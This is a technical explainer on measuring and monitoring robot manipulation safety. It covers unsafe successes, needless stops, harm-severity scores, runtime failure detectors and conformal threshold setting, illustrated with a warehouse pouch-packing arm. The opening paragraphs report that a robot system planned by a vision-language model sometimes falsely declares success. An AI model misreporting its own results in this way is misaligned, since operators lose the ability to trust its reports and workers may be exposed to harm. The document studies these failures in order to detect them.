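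Robot systems sometimes report success when they have failed. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) tested a system in which a vision-language model plans the task, while a learned policy and conventional motion routines control a simulated arm. In an early evaluation, the system failed in 231 of 352 attempts at long tasks. In 79% of those failures, it ended the attempt before time ran out because it reached a limit on planning turns, gave up, or wrongly declared success.

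A judge in the warehouse would score those endings differently. Giving up can be a safe stop if the robot signals and has broken no limit, but a false declaration of success is at best a silent failure. The 79% combines the two, and Dey and colleagues scored task completion, not harm, so the figure shows that robots often end attempts early but not whether they end them safely. The robot also stood idle for 39% of the control steps in failed attempts. Without a signal, a worker cannot tell whether an idle arm is waiting for its next plan or has given up. The finished system's one check on false reports is to accept a declaration of success only when the gripper is empty, and the crushed pouch would pass that check.

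**Stopping after the damage.** A rollout is an unsafe failure if the gripper splits a pouch, even if an alarm goes off a fifth of a second later and the arm halts and reports the problem. The quick stop may have kept a small leak from becoming a large one. Evaluators should credit that in a separate severity score and still classify the rollout as an unsafe failure.

### Why a needless stop takes a second trial

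A judge can identify the other five outcomes from a single recording, but not a needless stop, because that depends on what would have happened if the arm had continued. An arm that stops in front of a pouch it would have packed can produce the same recording as one that stops in front of a pouch it would have burst.

In simulation, the packing team can restore the exact state at the moment of the stop, switch off the alarm and let the policy continue. With a real robot, the team needs a matched trial, with the same pouch in the same place under the same lamps. It can approximate the paired attempts in LIBERO-MAX by replaying the arm's recorded motions up to the stop, but the match will not be perfect because a soft pouch settles a little differently each time.

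It is often easier to let the alarm record warnings without stopping the arm. ManiGuard's safety monitor checks every step but never interrupts, so each rollout gives both the monitor's output and the result the robot reaches without a stop. The packing team could do the same with pouches of rice and, for corrosive goods, with the same packaging filled with water. It does not need to repeat stops in the "always stop" column, because the envelope required them regardless of what would have happened next.

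Repeating the trial once without the stop may not show whether the stop was needed, since the same policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the arm stops at a pouch, and in ten matched trials without the stop it packs the pouch cleanly eight times and splits it twice. The stop then had about an 80% chance of being needless. The team can count it as 0.8 of a needless stop and 0.2 of a safe one, or decide before testing how likely a split must be for a stop to count as safe, based on what is in the pouch.

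### Harm within successful rollouts

Several benchmarks from 2026 test for harm in rollouts that earlier benchmarks would have scored as successes, and all find a good deal of it. In ManiGuard, 6% to 21% of a trained policy's successes broke a safety rule, depending on the policy. Two of the policies succeeded almost equally often, in 32.0% and 31.8% of rollouts, but one broke a rule in 23.8% of rollouts and the other in 17.5%. Safety problems persisted when Peng and colleagues changed the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the objects' positions or the background.

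Fan and colleagues added their limits to existing benchmarks without changing the tasks. On LIBERO, the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% still broke a limit in 18% to 28% of rollouts. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. More capable policies were not noticeably safer there. One policy succeeded in 43.1% of rollouts and stayed within the limits in 52.0%, while another succeeded in 81.9% and stayed within them in 50.1%.

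These percentages depend on where the limits are set. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful rollout by every policy broke a limit, so either the task cannot be done gently or the limit is too strict for it. When Fan and colleagues varied the limits from half to two and a half times their original values, the ranking of the policies changed little, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the percentages. Simulated contact forces are also inexact, but a small trial on a real arm, scored from video, also found unsafe successes, 4 out of 26.

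Across 18,000 rollouts, the robots broke a limit more often when they failed (58%) than when they succeeded (22%). But checking only the failures would have missed 3,324 unsafe successes.

Recording the harm also allows a policy to be trained to avoid it. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful rollouts that began from the same state, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. The share of rollouts within the limits rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Ordinary success scores could not have been used for this training, because they would have been the same for both rollouts in each pair.

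### Scoring how bad the harm was

A contact of 201 newtons and one of 500 both break a 200-newton limit. To tell them apart, Fan and colleagues measure how far each rollout went over the limit:

depth = min(1, (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit)).

The severe value for force is 400 newtons, so 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 or more scores 1. A rollout that stays within every limit scores 0, and any other rollout gets the score of its worst violation. The Violation Severity Index is the average score over all rollouts.

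The severity index can rank policies differently from a count of unsafe successes. Of the nine policies tested in kitchens, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3% of rollouts, but the worst severity index, 0.318. This is partly because π0 succeeded in only 32.4% of rollouts, which limited its unsafe successes, while the index also covers failures.

Depth does not take account of what the robot hit. A blow of 300 newtons scores the same on a steel shelf as on a hand. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, bring in the victim with a formula that comes with their simulator, FailBench. It starts by assuming that the robot has failed and estimates the harm that would follow:

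impact = Σ P(interaction | failure) × S.

The sum covers every pairing of a possible source of harm (the arm, the object it holds, or that object's contents) with something nearby that it could harm. P is the probability of harmful contact between the two, given the robot's current position, and S is how severe that contact would be. A motion planner can multiply this impact by a chosen weight, add it to the penalty for moving, then pick the path with the lowest total.

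Suppose the packing arm has to stop while it holds a pouch of drain cleaner above a worker's forearm. Assume, for illustration, that freezing there has a 5% chance of causing a spill on the worker, with a severity of 100, so its impact is 5. Setting the pouch down quickly on the conveyor has a 30% chance of splitting it, with a severity of 5, so its impact is 1.5. Setting it down is better, although it is six times as likely to cause some harm.

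The formula is accurate only if its probabilities are. Nguyen and colleagues simulated an arm carrying an object along four paths across a table, where some objects had a severity of 10 and others 2. They ran each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop in each run. The formula correctly identified the least and most harmful paths, but it rated the worst as less than twice as harmful as the best (0.430 against 0.236), while the simulation showed about a twentyfold difference (5.6 against 0.27). The formula estimates P from the overlap between two objects' outlines seen from above, which doesn't account for bouncing or rolling. The simulated figures are also rough, because only about 15 drops were expected per path.

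For harm that has already happened, the judge needs only the severity. The full formula is more useful for near misses, such as the box held over a worker's head, which could have fallen.

### Comparing two robots

Suppose the packing team tests two robots on 100 pouches each, again with illustrative numbers. Both succeed 70 times. In the other 30 rollouts, Robot A stops safely 27 times and fails unsafely 3 times, while Robot B stops safely 5 times and fails unsafely 25 times. Their success rates are the same, but Robot A stops safely in 90% of its unsuccessful rollouts, compared with 17% for Robot B.

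Robot C shows why the team should not rank robots by that percentage. It has the same policy as Robot A, plus an alarm that goes off at every pouch.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Stops without harm | 27 | 5 | 100 |
| Unsafe failures | 3 | 25 | 0 |
| Non-successes that end safely | 90% | 17% | 100% |

Robot C gets a perfect score even though it packs nothing. Matched trials would show that about 70 of its 100 stops were unnecessary.

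Real policies have earned good safety scores in much the same way. *SafeStage* (2026), another simulated benchmark, warns that a policy may break few rules because it rarely acts or fails before reaching the dangerous part of the task. Peng and colleagues found that policies without training on their tasks looked safe in 78% to 83% of rollouts but succeeded in less than 2%. In half to four-fifths of those "safe" rollouts, the robot never touched an object that mattered to the task. Among all rollouts in which it did touch one, it broke a rule in 30% to 54%.

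Measuring how often a robot breaks rules only in rollouts where it touched something prevents it from looking safe because it did nothing. After training, the SmolVLA policy broke rules in 37.3% of all rollouts, up from 16.8%. But it also handled objects far more often, and it broke rules in a smaller share of the rollouts where it touched something. A warehouse using the robot needs both figures, since the rate across all rollouts indicates how much harm to expect in a day's work, and the rate in rollouts with contact indicates how carefully the robot handles what it picks up.

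The percentage of non-successes that end safely can also fall when a robot improves. If Robot A's developers turned 20 of its 27 safe stops into clean successes, it would have 90 successes, 7 safe stops and the same 3 unsafe failures. The percentage would drop from 90% to 70%.

The percentage also doesn't count harm during successful rollouts. If 21 of Robot A's 70 successes broke a harm limit and none of Robot B's did, then harm occurred in 24 of Robot A's rollouts and 25 of Robot B's. A buyer should ask for all six counts, the harm limits used, and enough trials to rule out luck.

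## Detecting at run time that the robot is about to fail

The six counts describe rollouts that have already ended. To prevent some of the failures, the packing team needs a runtime monitor, a program that raises an alarm in time. Most monitors compute a score each time the policy produces a chunk of motions, and raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold. What a monitor measures determines which data it needs, how long it takes and which failures it misses.

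### Why an accurate alarm can still be useless

Researchers usually judge a monitor's accuracy over whole rollouts. Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of failed rollouts in which the alarm went off and the percentage of successful rollouts in which it stayed silent. A monitor that always raises the alarm scores 50%, as does one that never raises it. Another common measure, the AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed rollout a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

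Neither measure accounts for when the alarm goes off, so even a timer set to the end of the rollout would detect every unfinished task. Suppose the packing arm grips a pouch of drain cleaner three seconds into a ten-second rollout and splits it at five seconds. An alarm at four seconds would leave time to stop the arm, but one at nine seconds, when the drain cleaner is already on the conveyor, would count just as much towards accuracy.

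Detection time is the share of the rollout that has passed when the alarm first goes off. A monitor can do well on this measure too without being any use, because one that raises the alarm at the start of every rollout has a detection time of zero. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, therefore combine detection time with precision, the share of alarms that occur in rollouts that really fail. For a failed rollout e and a threshold τ, they define the penalised detection time:

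PDT_e(τ) = t, if the score first reaches τ at time t (with the whole rollout counted as 1)

PDT_e(τ) = 1, if the score never reaches τ.

If a monitor raises the alarm at times 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in three failed rollouts and misses a fourth, which counts as 1, its average detection time is 0.5. Seligmann and colleagues calculate this average and the precision at every possible threshold, and discard any threshold that another one beats. The area under the curve through the remaining points is the AUCPDT, and a lower value means earlier alarms at the same precision.

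The AUCPDT compares the time of the alarm with the end of the rollout rather than with the moment something went wrong. Seligmann and colleagues chose this because marking that moment by hand takes a lot of work and is arbitrary when a robot may retry. The packing team's force log and video show when the arm first broke a harm limit, which is a better reference point. The team can count how many alarms came early enough for the arm to stop before that moment.

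### Distance from the training data

A policy turns each camera image into long lists of numbers, called features, and computes its motions from them. Features from a glossy pouch may be unlike any from the 400 carton demonstrations. A monitor can measure how far they are from the demonstration features, and it needs only examples of success to do this.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) compares several such measures in a system called FAIL-Detect. The most consistent, logpZO, uses a second network trained to transform features from successful demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. At run time, this network transforms the latest features, and the score is the squared distance of the result from zero. The score should be low for familiar features and high for unfamiliar ones.

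Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and on two real tasks with a pair of Franka arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. In simulation, the score logpZO was among the three most accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and among the three fastest to detect failures in 7 of 8. When they picked the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. It would probably be somewhat lower for a team that had to choose a score in advance.

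The scores often jumped when something visibly went wrong, such as the square slipping out of the gripper. This suggests that they track real problems, but an alarm at that moment is too late to prevent a drop.

False alarms were a bigger problem. The real-world tests included a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, and a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. Most methods did worse in these tests with thresholds set under familiar conditions, and some flagged nearly every rollout, including the successes. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

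VLA-FAIL measures distance with a formula that needs no second network. For an observation o, its score is

max over s of (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ (Σ_s + λI)⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s).

f_s is the list of features from which the policy computes the s-th motion in the chunk. μ_s is the mean of those features over the training data, and Σ_s is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary and which ones vary together. The term λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviations from the mean relative to the usual spread. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature and 0.25 in the second.

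Many policies start each chunk from random noise, which also affects the features. VLA-FAIL uses the same noise for every score, so changes in the score come from the observation. It needs access to the policy's internals and one pass over its training data, which took about an hour for one real task.

FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, uses random network distillation. One network has random weights that never change, and a second is trained to reproduce its outputs on features from successful rollouts. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar features, so FIPER uses the size of the difference as its score. It adds up the scores from a short window of recent steps, because policies can often recover from briefly unfamiliar inputs.

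These distances don't measure whether the policy works on the new input. They can also miss failures on familiar inputs, such as the cup from the training data whose handle faces the wall.

### Disagreement between plans

The packing arm carries out only the first five of the 16 motions in each chunk, so the last 11 motions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 11 of the new one. If the old plan passed left of a pouch and the new one passes right, the policy may be about to fail.

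Sentinel, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early monitor built on this idea. Its faster half, STAC, samples many possible chunks at each step and measures how much the overlapping parts of successive batches differ. When Xu and colleagues ran STAC with 256 samples, it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO. The packing arm needs a new chunk every quarter of a second, so a check that slow would finish almost six chunks late. In nearly all of Xu and colleagues' tests, STAC also detected failures only after a successful rollout would have ended, possibly in part because it adds up its scores from the start of the rollout. The FIPER paper found that such totals identify failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer.

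VLA-FAIL compares only one new chunk with the previous one. It averages the differences between the two sets of planned hand positions and divides the average by how far the hand is about to move, because a one-centimetre disagreement matters more in a slow, precise motion than in a fast swing. Policies sometimes change plan for good reasons, so each update to the running score weights the new score at 10% and the old running score at 90%. This smoothing delays the alarm. If the packing arm's plans suddenly became inconsistent, the running score would take seven chunks, or 1.75 seconds, to rise halfway to its new level.

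Seligmann and colleagues tested this check and the Mahalanobis distance on two VLA models, π0.5 and X-VLA, using six real tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts per policy on each, and the changed conditions of LIBERO-Plus. Checking the plans worked well when the failing robot became jerky. The Mahalanobis distance often did better when the robot repeated the same failed attempt or fell back on a standard motion that did not fit the scene. VLA-FAIL raises the alarm if either score passes its threshold, and computing both adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds per chunk.

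The combination was more dependable across tasks, but not always better than its parts. On a real kitchen task with π0.5, the plan check alone did better, with an AUCPDT of 0.17 against 0.28 for the combination.

The simulated results show why timing needs its own measure. On X-VLA's LIBERO-Plus rollouts, STAC separated failures from successes almost perfectly, with an area of 1.00 under the curve of precision against the share of failures caught, compared with 0.94 for VLA-FAIL. But VLA-FAIL raised its alarms earlier, so its AUCPDT, where lower is better, was 0.18 against STAC's 0.31. VLA-FAIL's AUCPDT rose to 0.47 when the policy was π0.5, so the choice of policy can matter more than the choice of monitor.

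FIPER also samples a batch of chunks, but it measures their entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups and high when they scatter. Suppose a policy sometimes plans to pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. If the plans for each side are similar to one another, the variance across all the plans would be high, but their entropy would stay fairly low.

FIPER raises the alarm only when both the entropy and the random-network score exceed their thresholds. Its developers tested it on simulated block sorting, block stacking and pushing a T-shaped object, and on real robots that folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. They used 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real task to train the random-network score and set the thresholds.

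| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 78% | 0.30 |
| logpZO | 69% | 0.35 |
| STAC | 68% | 0.42 |

FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% on the sorting task to 96% on the chair task. The detection times exclude failures that each monitor missed, so they are not comparable with VLA-FAIL's. The developers also chose each method's window length and threshold type using its results on the same five tasks, which probably makes all the figures look better than they should.

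Overall, FIPER caught 92% of failures but raised the alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. At those rates, if the packing arm would pack 900 of the 1,000 pouches safely, FIPER would catch 92 of the 100 failures and interrupt 315 good rollouts. When the developers let either score raise the alarm and used a different type of threshold, the average detection time fell to 0.20, but false alarms rose to 57% of successful rollouts. That trade-off might be reasonable when the pouches hold drain cleaner.

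A policy can also be consistently wrong. Seligmann and colleagues note that VLA-FAIL may miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. If the packing arm smoothly put every pouch into the wrong box, its features and plans might both look normal.

### Probes trained on failures

A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. *SAFE* (2025) trained a probe, a small network of one or two layers, on successful and failed rollouts to estimate from a VLA model's features whether a rollout would fail. It labelled each rollout only by its outcome, so nobody had to mark when the trouble began.

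In one set of simulated rollouts, features from failures on different tasks fell into the same region, called the "failure zone". A successful rollout stayed outside it, while a rollout in which the robot dropped a pot entered it after the drop. If the policy's features are similar across failures on different tasks, a probe might detect failures on tasks it was not trained on.

To test this, the researchers held some tasks back from training. On these held-out tasks, the better of two probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 across four combinations of policy and simulator. The best alternative, which compared new features with stored examples of success and failure, scored 0.74. On tasks included in training, the best probe scored 0.82 and the best alternative 0.81, so the probes' advantage was mostly on held-out tasks. The monitors designed to learn only from successes did worse on held-out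 tasks, with 0.71 for logpZO and 0.66 for random network distillation, even though the researchers gave them failures too.

The researchers also recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real Franka arm, and the same probe again did best on held-out tasks. The probe adds less than a millisecond per step. In simulation, it detected many failures early in the rollout, sometimes before a person judged that the robot had failed or needed help. On the real arm, however, the researchers' examples include alarms that came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

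The expensive part is the data. The real-robot test needed 390 failures, and the packing team has none involving pouches.

### Models of how things should move

When a carton slips, the gripper keeps rising but the carton does not. A monitor can detect this mismatch without access to the policy's internals if it has a model of how the object should move with the robot.

In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a model from successful demonstrations. An image-segmentation program outlines the object in each frame and marks points across it. A network then estimates how probable the points' recent movement is, given the task and the positions of the arm and gripper. Less probable movement gets a higher score. RC-NF responds within 100 milliseconds.

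Zhou and colleagues tested RC-NF by causing three kinds of fault in simulation: the gripper stayed open when it should have closed, the object slipped, or the arm headed for the wrong compartment. RC-NF's average AUROC was about 8% higher than that of the best alternative, GPT-5 (0.85). FAIL-Detect scored 0.72. On the wrong-compartment fault, GPT-5 and two other vision-language models from 2025 did no better than guessing, though current models may do better.

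The researchers chose these faults in advance, and each directly affects how the robot and object move together. Flexible packaging would be harder because a pouch changes shape as the arm lifts it, so a model trained on cartons might classify a good lift as a fault. The segmentation program could also lose track of a transparent bag.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one network, a world model, to predict the features of the coming scene from the current image and the policy's next chunk of planned motions. A second network estimates from the sequence of predictions so far whether the rollout will fail. Foresight needs only images and planned motions at run time, but it needs labelled successes and failures for training.

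Foresight is meant for long tasks, in which the same image can be a good or bad sign depending on what came before. An object on the table is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. In simulated household tasks averaging more than 8,000 steps, Foresight had a balanced accuracy of 78%, against 64% for the best alternative. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, 0.76 against 0.72, so much of the gain in balanced accuracy may depend on where the researchers set the thresholds. On real robots, its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93 in the three of four settings where it did best. A version that judged each moment separately performed close to chance, which supports the idea that history matters.

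### Vision-language models as judges

An arm that smoothly packs the wrong item may not trigger the alarms based on features or plans. A vision-language model can compare the scene with the instruction. Sentinel's slower component did this by asking a general-purpose model questions about video of the robot's progress.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a model specifically to detect robot failures. Guardian uses the instruction for one step of a task, and images taken before and after that step, to judge whether the robot completed it. It can also check the plan before the robot moves.

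Pacaud and colleagues created most of their training examples of failure without making a real robot fail. In simulation, they altered the robot's motions, for example so that the gripper did not close. With recordings of real robots, they kept the images and changed the instruction, so that a successful attempt at one step became a failed attempt at another. They also replaced some "after" images with the "before" image to show a robot that had achieved nothing. This gave them more than 36,000 examples, including successes and faulty plans.

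On three sets of real-world images that were not in its training data, Guardian correctly judged 77% to 86% of steps. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored 77% to 80%. Adding Sentinel's questions to GPT-4o did not improve any of its results and lowered its accuracy on one set from 79% to 66%.

Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per check when it writes out its reasoning and 0.68 seconds when it gives only the answer, which is slightly less accurate. Both are too slow to guide the packing arm from one chunk to the next. The larger delay comes from checking each step only after the robot has finished it, so Guardian could detect that a pouch had split but could not prevent it.

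Late checks can still help a robot complete its task. Pacaud and colleagues let a real robot retry up to three times after a negative verdict. With Guardian, successes across three tasks rose from 34 to 44 out of 60 in normal conditions, and from 9 to 38 out of 60 when a person moved or swapped the objects. The same underlying model without Guardian's special training also helped when people interfered, but it reduced successes in normal conditions from 34 to 28, so a poor monitor can make a working robot worse.

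### Should an alarm detect novelty or failure?

In *EqC*, Zhang and colleagues argue that an alarm should track failure rather than unfamiliarity. A capable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene, and stopping it when it can do so is unnecessary. Policies also fail in ordinary scenes, through slips, hidden objects and compounding errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore check monitors' alarms only against whether the rollout succeeded, regardless of how strange it looked.

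In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) changed only the images that OpenVLA, a VLA model, received in a simulator. The starting states, physics, instructions and success criterion stayed the same. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

A perfect novelty detector, which raises the alarm exactly when the rectangle is present, would catch 83 of the 126 failures and miss the 43 that occurred with normal images. It would also interrupt 17 of the 74 successes, giving a balanced accuracy of about 71%.

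Mahato and Ren also ran 100 attempts with altered colours and recorded no failures. If the detector raised the alarm for those images too, it would interrupt 117 of 174 successful attempts, and its balanced accuracy would fall to 49%. But the policy failed 43 times with normal colours, and its lack of failures with altered ones is hard to explain, so this second calculation deserves less weight.

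A real novelty monitor might detect more of the 43 failures, because a rollout that is going wrong often creates unfamiliar scenes itself. This is how errors compound, and it is why monitors trained only on successes can detect failures.

Training on failures has problems too. Mahato and Ren fitted a simple probe to OpenVLA's internal activity in the steps before a failure. When a rectangle covered part of the image, the probe distinguished those steps from earlier ones in failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, but the test reused the tasks and starting positions from the training data. When they shifted the image instead, the AUROC fell to 0.69. With normal images, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some may have been justified, since many attempts failed, but a warehouse could not stop its arm that often.

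One reason for so many warnings is that a monitor has many chances to be wrong in each rollout. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each of the packing arm's 40 or so chunks, it would interrupt 87% of good rollouts. A threshold has to account for the whole rollout. Conformal prediction, a method of setting thresholds from past scores, can do this.

The reasons for learning only from successes are mainly practical. The FIPER paper points out that causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Xu and colleagues add that a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect them all. In their simulations, one policy for putting a square on a peg dropped the square too early or too late, failed to pick it up, or left it tilted in several different ways. A probe trained on some of these failures might miss the others.

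Zhang and colleagues' argument concerns what an alarm should predict, while the scarcity of failures limits how developers can build one. Zhang and colleagues' monitor, EqC, learns from demonstrations but is meant to predict failure. They train the policy to improve each chunk in small steps, and the monitor checks whether those steps follow the pattern learned from the demonstrations. On LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, it caught 77.9% of failures and raised false alarms in 8.5% of successes. The main drawback is that developers have to train the policy this way.

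A monitor that learns only from successes must still be tested on failures to measure what share of them it catches. The packing team can collect these failures from the same trials with rice and water that it uses to identify needless stops.

A novelty alarm is still useful for inputs in the "always stop" column of the operating envelope. For example, if nobody has tested transparent bags, the arm should stop at one even if it would probably succeed. In the "succeed" column, the same alarm would cause needless stops, so a failure alarm fits better.

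Neither kind of alarm is designed to detect harm during a successful rollout. EqC, for example, labels rollouts only by whether the robot finished the task. To train a probe that detects such harm, the team would also have to label its rollouts by whether the robot stayed within the harm limits.

### Choosing a monitor

The choice depends mostly on what the team can access, which recordings it has and how long the robot can wait.

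| What the team has | Monitor to try first | Time per check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping chunks, but no access to the policy's internals | VLA-FAIL's plan check alone | Very little | Smooth, confident mistakes |
| The policy's internals and training data, but no failures | VLA-FAIL | 1–3 ms | Mistakes with familiar features and steady plans |
| A policy that can sample many chunks quickly, and 10–50 successful rollouts | FIPER | Grows with the number of samples | Failures that raise only one of its two scores |
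| The policy's internals and dozens of failures per task | SAFE | Under 1 ms | Kinds of failure absent from its training data |
| Video, joint readings and successful demonstrations | RC-NF | Under 100 ms | Failures in which the object moves normally |
| Images, planned motions and labelled failures on long tasks | Foresight | One run of a world model | Kinds of failure absent from its training data |
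| A second or more between steps | Guardian | 0.7–4.3 s | Anything it needs to catch during a step |

The packing team trained its own policy, so it has access to the internals and the 400 demonstrations. But it has no recorded failures with pouches and only a quarter of a second per chunk for detection, so VLA-FAIL is the natural starting point. The team can first let it record warnings in the trials with rice without stopping the arm. Those recordings would show how many warnings come before the damage. Once they include a few dozen failures, the team could use them to train a probe like SAFE's.

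A vision-language model could then inspect each box after the arm lets go, when a delay of a few seconds matters less. It might catch a crushed pouch or a wrong item that the faster monitor missed. The force limits and the floor scanner should work independently of all these monitors, because Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL has no formal guarantee and that robots near people cannot rely on it alone.

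## Setting the alarm threshold

Someone has to decide how high a monitor's score must be to stop the arm. If the packing team picks this threshold by eye, it cannot predict how many good rollouts the alarm will interrupt. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the scores of past successful rollouts and limits the chance of a false alarm in a new one. The limit holds only if the new rollout resembles the past ones, which is a serious restriction for a robot that must work with new packaging and lighting.

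### Calibration with 99 rollouts

The team first runs the arm on cartons under the daytime lamps until it has recorded 99 safe successes. During these runs, the alarm records scores but does not stop the arm. The team cannot reuse the 400 demonstrations, because a person steered the arm in them and the monitor was trained on them. The team should also exclude unsafe successes, because including them would calibrate the threshold to scores that accompany harm.

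Each rollout gives about 40 scores, one per chunk. The team keeps only the highest score from each rollout, because a single score above the threshold raises the alarm. It then sorts the 99 scores it kept and, for a false-alarm rate of 5%, sets the threshold at the 95th smallest.

This works because, if the next successful rollout takes place under the same conditions as the others, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places on the list once it is added. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, which has a 5% chance.

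For n calibration rollouts and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean "round up". Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show that the limit holds for any score, good or bad, and any distribution of the data. The argument needs only exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new rollouts is equally likely.

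Each rollout contributes one number, so the 5% false-alarm rate applies to the whole rollout and does not accumulate over 40 chunks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a constant threshold for each task in much the same way, with a 10% target.

### How many rollouts are enough

The formula cannot set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate from fewer than 19 successful rollouts, because the rank it requires is higher than the number of rollouts. In the real-robot tests of FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 23 successful rollouts to set the width of each threshold. With 12 rollouts, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed on the false-alarm rate is 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

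The "+ 1" in the formula also matters when the sample is small. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves it out, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate. With 20 rollouts, the uncorrected rule would pick the 19th smallest score instead of the 20th, which raises the chance of a false alarm from 1 in 21 to 2 in 21.

Even with 99 rollouts, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. The true rate may differ because the set it did collect may contain unusually low or high scores. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for this spread, the true rate will lie between about 2% and 9% nine times in ten. They suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes.

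A team that cannot collect 1,000 scores can choose a higher threshold instead. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a version of the method that gives a chosen level of confidence that the threshold computed from the calibration set meets the target. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is no more than 5%, the packing team would use the 98th smallest of its 99 scores. With this higher threshold, the alarm would miss more failures.

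### Thresholds that change during a rollout

Some moments produce high scores even when everything goes well. If the score always jumps as the gripper closes, a constant threshold has to be set above that jump, so it will miss smaller rises while the arm is carrying the item.

Xu and colleagues use a threshold that varies with time. They split the successful rollouts into two groups. From the first, they calculate the average score μ_t at each moment t and a measure of the usual spread, σ_t. For each rollout i in the second group, they find the largest deviation from that average. In the notation that Zhang and colleagues use for the same method in Foresight, this is

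R_i = max over t of (s_t − μ_t) / σ_t,

where s_t is the rollout's score at time t. Each rollout again gives one number, so the team can sort these numbers and use the rank formula to pick one of them, q. The threshold at time t is then

δ_t = μ_t + qσ_t.

Suppose the packing arm's score averages 6 during the grasp, with a spread of 2, and averages 2 while the arm carries the item, with a spread of 0.5. If q is 3, the threshold is 12 during the grasp and 3.5 afterwards. A score of 5 while the arm is carrying a pouch would raise the alarm, but would not do so under a constant threshold of 12.

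Splitting the calibration rollouts into two groups requires more data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) puts 30% of its rollouts in the first group and 70% in the second. At that ratio, the packing team would need about 141 successes to keep 99 in the second group.

Alarms can come much earlier with a varying threshold. Xu and colleagues tried one with STAC, the monitor that compares batches of plans. On a task that involved putting a square on a peg, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. A successful rollout took 151 steps. But accuracy dropped in three of their eight comparisons, so it is worth testing whether a varying threshold helps.

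### What the 5% does not cover

The calibration set contains no failures, so it cannot limit how many failures the alarm misses. A monitor that produced random numbers would still meet the 5% false-alarm target, but it would raise the alarm in only about 5% of failures.

The limit also does not apply separately to each kind of item. If 5% of the cartons are unusually tall, the alarm could go off for every tall carton and no others, and the overall rate would still be 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating each group separately when its members need equal treatment. The packing team can do this for any group it can recognise before the arm moves, such as items with a certain shape in the stock records. Each group then needs at least 19 successes of its own.

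To limit missed failures, the team needs recordings of failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrates on unsafe cases instead of safe ones, and needs only about 1/ε of them for a miss rate of ε. With 19 recorded failures, the packing team could take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the lowest of those 19 scores. The next failure would then have at most a 1 in 20 chance of staying below the threshold. To limit late alarms too, the team should count only the scores from before the arm broke a harm limit.

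This version puts no limit on false alarms. In Luo and colleagues' tests on driving and robotic grasping, false alarms stayed below 1% in many setups, but a weaker score would have produced more. Luo and colleagues also warn that misses can be correlated. One driver seldom faces two collisions, but a company with many vehicles could have several missed warnings at once. A warehouse faces the same risk, since all its arms may work under the same dim lamps.

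### Why new light and packaging break the limit

The argument about 100 equally likely places fails when the next item is a glossy pouch. Its reflections may raise the monitor's score even when the arm packs it correctly, so the new score is more likely to land near the top of the list. The 5% alarm might then interrupt 30% or even 90% of good pouch rollouts. The shift can also lower the scores, which keeps false alarms rare but may cause the alarm to miss more failures.

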